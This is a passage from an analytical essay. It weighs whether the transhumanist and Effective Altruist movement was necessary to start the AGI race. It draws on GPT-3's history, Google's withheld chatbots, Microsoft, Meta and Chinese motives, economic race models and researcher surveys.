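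Luan also gives a commercial reason for OpenAI's boldness. He had to explain to recruits why OpenAI was more than a smaller Google Brain, and his answer was its few giant projects. Branwen similarly argues that OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Many start-ups with no view about the Singularity gamble for the same reason. Luan credits Sutskever's constant talk of a world covered in data centres, but adds that the direction became clear only once the results came in.

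The sum was also small by industry standards. GPT-3's entire computing bill was probably close to the $44 million that Google had paid to hire Hinton and two students in 2012. Other companies were already spending heavily on larger models for ordinary reasons. According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), training Google's 2016 translation system took about 350 times as many calculations as the trend for language models at the time. Training Meena, a Google chatbot of January 2020, took more than a third as many as training GPT-3.

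nostalgebraist, in *GPT-3*, a sceptical review written soon after the release, called the model just a bigger GPT-2 and pointed out that several research groups had been making transformers bigger since GPT-2 came out. The dates allow a rough check. The largest such models grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in February 2020. At that rate, somebody would have reached 175 billion in about January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. However, OpenAI had started this trend too, and Nvidia based its own large model closely on GPT-2.

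In October 2020, when no rival had come near GPT-3, Branwen doubted that Google or DeepMind would respond in time. DeepMind began training a larger model, Gopher, the following month. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 motivated them further. Gopher is evidence that a rival was seven months behind, but it doesn't show that the rival was free of the movement's influence, because they wanted the models partly for safety research.

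### The chatbots Google kept back

Meena is a better example of an independent effort. It began in about 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, according to Business Insider, and Shazeer joined later. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Shazeer then wrote a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. It adds that executives refused to release Meena because of concerns about safety and fairness. Shazeer's forecast is direct evidence that the prospect of trillions of dollars would have been reason enough to stake large sums on language models, even for someone who did not believe in AGI.

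Google published its paper on the chatbot Meena 34 months before ChatGPT came out, and announced a successor, LaMDA, 18 months before. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, an interview with LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, describes Google's version as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. People tend to think well of products they worked on, and Bard, which Google rushed out in early 2023, made a factual mistake in its first advertisement. Still, Google was clearly no more than a year or two behind, and in some respects it was ahead.

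Brin, more blunt than the official explanation, says Google "messed up" by not investing enough after the transformer paper, and was too scared to show people its chatbots because "chatbots say dumb things". This worry was more about embarrassment than extinction. The caution also made commercial sense, because Google's search engine already earned a fortune and the company could lose a lot of trust by giving silly answers.

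The unreleased chatbots are therefore strong evidence that the technology would have existed without OpenAI, but they also show that a company could have it for years without starting a race. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* recounts that the two researchers eventually quit. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. So Google's caution couldn't keep the technology private for long, because the people who understood it could leave. But by the time those chatbots opened, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for two years, which must have made investors easier to persuade.

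### Training from human feedback

A model that has only learned to predict text often rambles or fails to answer the question. OpenAI dealt with this by training its models on people's judgements. This step owes more to the movement than any other. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main early paper in June 2017. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. One network learned to predict the answers, and the robot then practised the movements that network scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers' purpose was safety, because they wanted to give machines goals that are too hard to write down as a formula.

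The method, which researchers who feared AI had helped to develop, made AI much easier to sell. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Researchers outside the safety community were working on similar methods. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had trained software agents on human approval in 2008. In mid-2019, two or three months before OpenAI first applied its method to language models, Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT and Google trained chatbots on signs of how people reacted in conversation. Google researchers also found a simpler substitute, showing in September 2021 that a model follows instructions much better after training on many examples of instructions with good answers. Google's LaMDA learned from ratings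 by paid workers. Without the safety researchers, chatbots would probably have been clumsier for about a year.

### How long the delay would have been

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. This is a weighted average of three guesses. The first, based on the average trend in training computation, was June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. The second allowed for some models always being well above that trend and was July 2020, two months after GPT-3. The third, 12 months, came from an offhand remark by one researcher. The first two guesses fall outside the 90% range, which Cottier accepts should probably be wider.

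Rethink Priorities' summary of the same research estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, somebody else would have found one or the other within about six months, with a range of 1 to 18. That looks too long for the scaling laws, since the MIT group had already published. It is probably too short for GPT-3 for our purposes, because the estimate assumes OpenAI's earlier models still existed. Without the movement, there might have been no GPT-2 for Nvidia and others to copy.

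The delay still couldn't have been very long, because training a model like GPT-3 kept getting cheaper. When Meta copied GPT-3 in 2022, the computing cost about $6 million, an eighth of what OpenAI had spent two years earlier. A company that would never have risked OpenAI's $49 million to test the effect of scale might well have spent $6 million. Part of the saving came from published methods and free software, some of which existed because of GPT-3. But much of it came from a newer Nvidia chip that was up to six times as efficient. Nvidia announced that chip two weeks before OpenAI published GPT-3, so it can't have designed the chip in response.

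As a rough estimate, removing the movement might have delayed pretraining by up to 6 months, the jump in scale by 6 to 24 months, and training from human feedback by up to 12 months. If these delays simply add up, a system like ChatGPT would have arrived 6 to 42 months later, most likely 18 to 24. The total would be shorter if the delays overlapped. It could also be longer, because DeepMind's victories at the board game Go in 2016 attracted students and money to the whole field, and without them everything might have moved more slowly. A delay of five years is therefore possible, but there is no evidence in the technical record for a delay of decades.

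ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the estimate puts its equivalent between May 2023 and May 2026. Even at the late end, the technology would exist by now, but a company would have had only about seven months to release it, alarm its competitors and start a race.

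## Companies and governments with other motives

Google, Microsoft, Meta and China's large technology companies have far more money than the futurist movement ever had, and most of the people who run them have weak ties to it or none. Their leaders all say they are now pursuing AGI or superintelligence. To test the strong claim, we need to know when each company adopted that goal. If a company wanted AGI before DeepMind and OpenAI made it look possible, that would be evidence that the race could have started without the movement, but a company that joined after ChatGPT may only have copied the goal.

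### Google and the ultimate search engine

In October 2000, when Google was two years old, an interviewer asked Larry Page what he would be doing in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google", he answered, in the transcript accompanying the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. He said such a search engine would understand everything on the web and know exactly what each user wanted, so it could answer almost any question. Page admitted that Google was nowhere near this, but thought it could get closer in small steps. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him telling a Stanford audience in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", a term computer scientists use for problems as hard as building a general intelligence.

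So the head of a rising company wanted something like AGI for search ten years before DeepMind existed. The commercial reasons then grew stronger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search*, compares the $80 million a year that Page said Google earned from search advertising in 2000 with just under $200 billion in 2024. One per cent of the later figure is about 40 times what OpenAI spent on all the computing for GPT-3. A company with that much to gain from slightly better answers has enough reason to fund large language models without a theory of the posthuman future.

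Torres nevertheless counts Page among the utopians. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) attributes to him the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. The wording is Max Tegmark's, from his summary in *Life 3.0* (2017) of what Page argued at a party. If the summary is fair, Page easily meets Torres's newer definition of a TESCREAList. Google also backed Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, and hired Kurzweil in 2012.

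Google is therefore not a clear example of a company with other motives. But the evidence of Page's futurism comes mostly from after 2008, and in 2000 he gave only two reasons for wanting AI, that it would make search better and that it was "tremendously interesting from an intellectual standpoint". His father was an AI professor, so he could easily have found it interesting without the Extropians' influence.

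Google's actions are less helpful to critics of the strong claim than this ambition is. For more than ten years, it used AI to improve search and advertising and didn't set up a laboratory to build AGI. Neural networks were weak for most of that time, so we can't tell whether Page lacked the technology or was content with small steps. When the technology improved, Google bought DeepMind, so we can't know what Google would have done alone.

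### Microsoft's fear of falling behind

Microsoft's motives are much easier to study because lawsuits have made many of its internal emails public. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. According to GeekWire, he had noticed that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. Microsoft won OpenAI as a customer from Amazon the next year. An internal presentation listed the benefits, including a better reputation in AI and publicity for the graphics chips in Microsoft's cloud.

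In August 2017, Altman asked for much more computing power, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a program to play the video game *Dota 2*. Microsoft turned him down. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, as saying he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was also "highly skeptical" of an immediate breakthrough. These executives were worried about Amazon, and Jason Zander, who worked on the cloud business, wrote that his worst case was OpenAI leaving for Amazon, bad-mouthing Microsoft and then sharing some big innovation with the competition.

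Microsoft's leaders therefore knew about OpenAI's goal in January 2018 and didn't think it was worth the price. Eighteen months later they invested $1 billion. In a June 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, published in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott explained what had changed. He had been dismissive while the AI laboratories were competing at games, and now called that a mistake. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce Google's language model BERT, even though its design was public. In the meantime Google had put similar models into its search engine, and Gmail's automatic suggestions were getting "scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind and was "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

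This email is close to conclusive evidence that commercial rivalry motivated the investment. Scott wrote it privately the month before, and Nadella endorsed it as his reason for investing. The court released it with long passages blacked out, so Scott may also have written about AGI, but fear of Google looks like enough of a motive by itself.

Microsoft was still driven by money and the fear of being displaced. Hood expected most of its gains to come from selling cloud computing. In April 2022, before a further $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profit. In January 2023 Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire,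 Nadella told the court in 2026 that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI. But Microsoft was a defendant, so he had good reason to stress the risk it took, and Zilis had reported in 2018 that several large companies were interested.

Gates wanted Microsoft to do its own AI research instead of betting on OpenAI, and it presumably would have done so if OpenAI had never existed. In February 2020, Microsoft published the largest language model of its kind. So Microsoft and Google would very probably have been competing over language models by the early 2020s, for the sake of search engines, email and cloud computing.

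They would have been less likely to call this a race to AGI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had suggested that OpenAI work with him on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", but sensed little interest. Scott was also impressed by "the scale of their ambition" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, which he thought was driving everything from chips to data centres. Two of those three laboratories owed something to the movement, so although Microsoft had ordinary reasons to react, it was reacting partly to the movement's work.

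### Meta's change of mind

Torres makes a partial exception for Meta, but told Midlane that Zuckerberg is also a transhumanist. If he is, the belief didn't lead him to pursue AGI for years. Meta, then called Facebook, had a leading AI laboratory from 2013, but Jerome Pesenti, the company's vice-president of AI until mid-2022, dismissed AGI as "technobabble", according to DailyAI's *Zuckerberg says Meta is joining the race to build AGI* (2024).

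Zuckerberg adopted the goal of building AGI in January 2024, fourteen months after ChatGPT came out. According to OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg's new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*, he told The Verge that Meta had concluded it needed general intelligence to build the products it wanted, and that saying so was important because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. AFP's *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024) described recruitment as the main purpose. Zuckerberg had no exact definition of AGI, and Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) noted that none of his competitors could clearly define it either.

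In July 2025 Zuckerberg raised his target to superintelligence. Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* said it was "now in sight" and promised one to everybody. He contrasted this with what he said others in the industry want, which is to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on handouts. People would use their personal superintelligence through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do, and Meta sells such glasses. Much of the letter's language is utopian, but it describes a future in which Meta's existing business becomes more important, as we'd expect under the justification hypothesis.

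Meta competed with Google for ten years without pursuing AGI. Its managers changed their minds when ChatGPT showed that such models could sell, and when they found it hard to hire people without making AGI a goal. The hiring difficulty gives ideology an indirect role. If some of the best researchers wanted to build AGI because of the movement, even a company with purely commercial motives had to adopt the movement's aim to hire them. But many researchers had wanted to build human-level machines since the 1950s, so the movement can't fully explain their ambition.

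### China before ChatGPT

China is the most important case because it has money, engineers and a government used to setting national goals, and because its AI pioneers never needed Thiel's funding. It also had AI policies before ChatGPT.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The plan covered factories, hospitals, cities, courts and defence. Its targets concerned the size and standing of an industry, and none was to build a machine that could do most human intellectual work. Japan's and America's programmes of the 1980s were similar in this respect.

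The plan wasn't independent of DeepMind either. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game people have played in China for more than two thousand years. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in China. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that year that the match against Lee was a kind of Sputnik moment for Chinese officials. That match probably made the plan more ambitious, but the government was already interested in AI, which the State Council had listed among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015.

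Two institutes in Beijing had larger aims. One, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, and began a project called Wu Dao in October 2020. By June 2021 it had a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, though the model used only some of them at a time. The academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said at the launch that the way to AGI was through big models and big computers. China therefore had a state-backed AGI effort seventeen months before ChatGPT, but the project started five months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Zhang's approach was essentially OpenAI's.

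The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is much harder to explain as imitation. Song-Chun Zhu, a specialist in computer vision, founded it in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, most recently as a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a 2017 essay he compared the intelligence of parrots and crows. A parrot can repeat what people say after hearing it many times, but doesn't know what the words refer to. A city crow worked out, without training on millions of examples, that cars can crack nuts and that it can safely collect the nuts when traffic lights stop the cars. Zhu regarded large language models as parrots and wanted machines that, like the crow, learn from little data, understand causes and act on their own values.

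Zhu was plainly pursuing AGI, but his method was close to the opposite of OpenAI's, and he has no known ties to the Extropians, the Rationalists or Effective Altruism. He drew on older research in statistics and vision. He also appealed to national rivalry: in March 2023 he urged China's political advisory body to give general AI the status that nuclear weapons and satellites had in the 1960s.

This looks like the independent AGI programme that would count heavily against the strong claim. In the earlier worked example, finding one was ten times as likely if the ideologies weren't necessary, and it cut our confidence from 30% to 4%. Zhu's institute deserves less weight than that. His ideas were independent, but his funding came from a state that DeepMind had helped to excite about AI, and the phrase "general artificial intelligence" was in wide use by 2020. If we treat the institute as only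 three times as likely on the assumption that the ideologies weren't necessary, our confidence falls from 30% to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 3) ≈ 12.5%.

The institute's work also doesn't amount to a race, because the institute had no close competitor using the same approach and didn't alarm American companies into spending more. The institute shows that a rich state will pay a respected scientist to pursue AGI without futurists being involved, but not that the state would have turned this into a national contest.

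### China after ChatGPT

The Communist Party's Politburo first publicly endorsed general AI on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. It called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to creating an environment that encouraged innovation, and to the risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover any versatile chatbot. "General-purpose" seems closer to what officials meant, because the measures Beijing's city government published a month later to promote it dealt with computing power, data, research on large models, and uses in medicine, finance and city services.

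The companies have been more explicit. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. In 2023 Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that its main motive was curiosity about what machines could do. He had no product in mind and paid for the work from the fund's profits. In 2024 he added that Chinese companies had spent decades making money from other people's inventions and should start contributing their own. People can be motivated by curiosity or national pride without believing in digital minds or space settlement.

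High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021, well before ChatGPT, though it also used computers for trading. Liang is therefore, like Bell Laboratories and ARPA, an exception to the principle that only believers pay for AI research with no product in sight. But he said that GPT-3 had shown him where AI was heading and that computing power would be the key. So although his motives were independent of the movement, his confidence that AGI could be reached came partly from OpenAI.

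Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, another company that aims at AGI, in March 2023. He had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and published on language models with researchers from Google, so he could have encountered ideas about scaling through academia, without the movement. But he founded the company four months after ChatGPT had shown investors what a chatbot could do.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, gave the most openly commercial reason. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that pursuing AGI was the company's primary goal and announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. He argued that if AGI arrived, the AI industry would probably become the world's largest, since it could affect or replace work that makes up about half of global output. This supports Nilsson's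 prediction about the urge to replace expensive workers, although Alibaba had by then seen ChatGPT and DeepSeek succeed.

The table puts these cases in order of date.

| Organisation | When it took up general AI | Main motive on record | What it had already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2000, as a distant ideal | Better search, intellectual interest | No AGI company of any size |
| Microsoft | 2019, by investing in OpenAI | Fear of Google and Amazon | DeepMind, OpenAI and BERT |
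| Beijing Institute for General AI | 2020 | A scientific theory of intelligence, national standing | AlphaGo |
| Beijing Academy of AI | 2020, with Wu Dao | National leadership in research | GPT-3 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Curiosity, national pride | GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
| Moonshot | 2023 | AGI as a research and business goal | ChatGPT |
| Meta | 2024 | Products and recruitment | ChatGPT |
| Alibaba | 2025 | A share of the world's wage bill | ChatGPT and DeepSeek |

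Only Google and Zhu's institute wanted general AI for reasons that didn't depend on OpenAI's results, and neither started a race. The other six had motives that would have existed without the movement, such as profit, curiosity and national pride, but they acted on them only after someone else had shown that large models worked. This is roughly what the timing claim predicts. It doesn't quite rule out the strong claim, because we can't observe what the six would have done without that evidence.

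### Whether China is racing to AGI at all

Many specialists doubt that China has joined the AGI race. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts on China and recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several people long insisted the country wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories didn't believe AGI was near or decisive. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what the government wants. The constraints include American limits on exports of advanced chips. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should be using AI by 2027 and 2030, but no date for AGI.

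Chinese commentators often reject the idea of a race altogether. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that experts urged America to stop seeing technology through a "winner-takes-all lens". A country that is behind has an interest in telling the leader not to race, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

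Chinese views were also changing by late 2026. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, thinks that Chinese AI companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. He notes that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Alibaba's Wu seems to be an exception on superintelligence. In September 2025 he said that it was the real goal and AGI only a starting point, but he was speaking at his own company's cloud computing conference, where every customer he convinced was likely to buy more computing power. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion", an idea I. J. Good published in 1965, could produce AI that threatens human survival.

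If the sceptics are right, China supports the strong claim a little. It is a vast country with excellent engineers and few futurists, and it built a large AI industry whose main goal, for years, was not AGI. But China was also poorer, started later and had worse chips, and any of these could explain the difference. It also produced powerful general-purpose models without AGI enthusiasts, and such models are most of what people fear or hope for from the race.

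### What keeps the race going

Profit alone could sustain the race, whatever started it, as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. A company that slows down reduces only its own chance of winning, while every company shares the benefit of a safer race. With more competitors, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

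The model's most striking result is that above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, a catastrophe would cost every company 100 whether or not it took part, and five equal companies are in a race with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Each can expect

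0.8 × 100/5 − 0.2 × 100 = −4.

All five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of them drops out and the risk stays the same, it gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the catastrophe. It can then expect −20, so it is better off staying in. With two companies and a 10% risk, each can expect 35, so both want to race. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies race because others are racing, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

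This matters for Torres's argument because ideology seems necessary to explain why the same people warn of extinction and build AGI. Longtermism explains this by making AGI the source of both paradise and doom, while the Chicago model explains it with ordinary self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may sincerely want regulation for selfish reasons, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to cut corners.

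Other economists have reached similar conclusions by different routes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to invest as fast as they can despite expecting losses. That result depends on the winner gaining a lot and later entrants gaining little. The pressure is weaker if companies can catch up cheaply by copying the leader, as several Chinese ones have done. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this reasoning to models of patent races from 1979 and the early 1980s. Economists therefore had a theory of ruinous technological races that didn't involve ideology before the Extropians organised.

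*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Two equally advanced companies both pause if they are only slightly ahead of what is safe, but both race if they are far ahead. One likely reason is that waiting for safety to catch up would take too long, and going further adds relatively little to a risk that is already high. The first company to push the technology well past the safe level can therefore change what is profitable for the others, even if it had unusual beliefs that they don't share.

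None of these models explains how the race began. The Chicago model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first to AGI. If they do, somebody should have started at once, since a single company facing a 5% risk in the example above could expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. Yet in 2010 the companies with the most money and talent did not start, because hardly anyone who ran them believed that the prize was real or within reach. DeepMind's founders and first investors did believe this. Economic incentives become the main driver once enough people share that belief, and by 2023 ChatGPT was convincing people far more effectively than Bostrom had.

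The sums now at stake make the AGI race hard to stop. GeekWire reports that OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud and that Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI. If everyone at both companies lost interest in the posthuman future, OpenAI would still need customers to pay those bills, and Microsoft would still want a return on its stake. Some researchers might leave, and executives might talk less about superintelligence, but both companies would probably keep building larger models as long as Google did.

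Rivalry between governments has become another reason to continue the race. In November 2024, a commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. American state rivalry is partly connected to the movement, since Jason Matheny, who once worked at Bostrom's institute, advised the White House on technology and national security in 2021 and 2022. But by 2026 the most powerful people involved were resisting the movement's advice. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and President Trump denounced attempts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". When Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, they agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents,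 but neither agreed to slow anything down.

Amodei's company may also have had commercial reasons for its proposal. But a founder with close ties to Effective Altruism was asking for a slower race, and two governments with no such ties refused. This counts against Torres's statement that the ideologies have "sustained" the race, at least as an account of what sustains it now, but not against the claim that they launched it.

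### AGI as a sales pitch

All of this assumes that the companies are trying to build AGI. Some critics think the goal is mainly a way to sell shares and influence governments. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York that studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of AGI has a "market-boosting function". As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to pay for more data centres, and the few companies that already own data centres benefit most. The institute says AGI also serves as "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by arguing that people are failing to solve climate change anyway and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Governments also get an excuse not to regulate, which is that if one company or country doesn't build AGI, another will.

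OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. A company can pursue that goal without any opinion about minds, including posthuman ones.

In October 2025 Will Douglas Heaven took the argument further in *MIT Technology Review*. He compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory that survives every failed prediction because believers can always move the date, and wrote that it had hijacked an entire industry. He also traced the idea to Goertzel, Legg and others on the fringes of AI. By his account, they believed in AGI before companies used it as a sales pitch, so on this point he is closer to Torres than to those who think money alone explains the race.

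If AGI is only a pitch, the companies are competing for customers, investors and political favour. Without the movement they would have needed another slogan, and they could probably have found one. In the 1980s American computer scientists and officials obtained a billion dollars for Strategic Computing by pointing to competition from Japan. Fear of China could have served the same purpose after 2017. The strong claim would then be true only of what the race is called.

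This view doesn't fit the early AGI companies well. A slogan is useful only if it appeals to its audience, and promising AGI put people off for most of the period in which these companies began. It didn't persuade Founders Fund to lead DeepMind's third round, or Microsoft to pay for more computers in 2017. Anyone who only wanted to raise money in 2010 would have done better to promise cleverer advertising, so the people who promised AGI instead probably meant it. By 2024, Zuckerberg was announcing the same goal to attract engineers, and it is much harder to tell whether he meant it.

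## Surveys, insiders' estimates and written alternative histories

Zuckerberg announced Meta's pursuit of AGI partly to attract engineers, so he evidently thought many of the best ones wanted to build it. Surveys give some idea of how common that wish is, but they can't show what researchers would have wanted without the futurist movement. To estimate that, people have mostly relied on insiders' guesses and, in one case, a detailed alternative history.

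### What AI researchers want

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

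*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* adds that a smaller group wanted to halt AGI research until people can fully control such systems, but most either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

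These results slightly support the strong claim. If most researchers have other priorities and don't trust scaling, then somebody with unusual convictions probably had to fund it. But a race doesn't need a majority of researchers. DeepMind had three founders, and 23% of the sample is about 109 people if everyone answered the question about priorities.

Asking researchers to choose between AGI and an acceptable balance of risks may also understate support for AGI, because a researcher can want both. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 47% called research on human-level reasoning essential and another 41.6% valuable. So nearly nine in ten of them wanted the field to work on at least one large part of AGI, which they could want without being transhumanists.

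Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so many of the percentages come from far fewer than 475 people. About 55% of respondents chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. If only 150 people answered the question about scaling, the 76% would have a margin of sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may also hold stronger views on it than their colleagues.

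Researchers can doubt that scaling will produce AGI without doubting that AGI can be built. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, that is, based on explicit logic and rules written by programmers. Many sceptics may therefore have preferred another route to the same goal. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, though the question was about current approaches in general. The answers are also subject to the illusion of consensus that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, since two people who both answer "unlikely" may be thinking of quite different machines.

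The survey's date matters more than any of this. The respondents answered by early 2025, and some have probably changed their minds since. By then they had lived through more than fourteen years of AGI companies and two years of ChatGPT, so the movement may have helped persuade the 23%. A survey from 2009 would be much more useful. The closest thing in the report is a remark that academics had a "general aversion to futuristic speculation", which fits Torres's memory of how hard it was to interest them in superintelligence. The share who put AGI first was probably well below 23% when DeepMind began.

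### Counting believers and counting their power

None of these numbers refutes Gebru and Torres, who never claimed that most AI researchers hold futurist beliefs. Torres can reply that the believers' power matters more than their number. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, and 100 of them decide which projects get money and computers. If all 100 were transhumanists and nobody else was, a random sample of 475 researchers would include about five of them. A pollster would report that about 1% of the field held the belief, even though that 1% made all the decisions about money and computers.

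This is a good reply, but it needs evidence of its own. Finding that most heads of AI companies are transhumanists wouldn't be enough, because we would also expect that under the justification hypothesis.

A better survey would cover the people who made the decisions, including those who said no. That means the founders and early employees of the AGI companies, the investors who turned DeepMind down, the researchers who declined OpenAI's offers, and the managers who shared out computing power at Google, Microsoft and Baidu. The pollster would ask when they first wanted to build or fund AGI, who had persuaded them, and what else they could have done with their time or money. Old emails would help check their memories.

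We could then compare people who had similar offers but different beliefs. Suppose 40 of 50 believers accepted an offer to join an early AGI company, but only 10 of 50 non-believers did. If belief caused the whole difference, then without it only about 20 of the 100 would have accepted, instead of 50. That would be strong evidence that ideology helped these companies recruit, although 20 researchers might still be enough to start a company. If believers and non-believers had accepted equally often, that would count against Torres's reply, at least on recruitment.

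### Altman's compliment to a critic

Without such a survey, the best evidence of this kind is what insiders say influenced them. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI comes from a Twitter post of 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) quotes at greater length. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning outside the range of ideas people could respectably discuss.

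Altman can judge some of these claims better than others. He knows firsthand why he started OpenAI. He knows about DeepMind's funding only from others, although several accounts confirm that Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. "More than anyone else" is an opinion, and a surprising one, since it means ranking Yudkowsky above Hinton, Sutskever, Hassabis and Altman himself.

The post was also a jab. Yudkowsky had warned for more than two decades that powerful AI would probably kill everybody, and the next month, as TIME (2023) reports, he called for a total halt to its development. Smoking Robot describes Altman as firing back after Yudkowsky had more or less blamed him and his contemporaries for the coming end of humanity. Telling Yudkowsky that he did more than anyone to bring AGI about is a good way to needle him, especially if the claim is exaggerated. They can't have been on terrible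 terms, though, because Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes the same month as the post.

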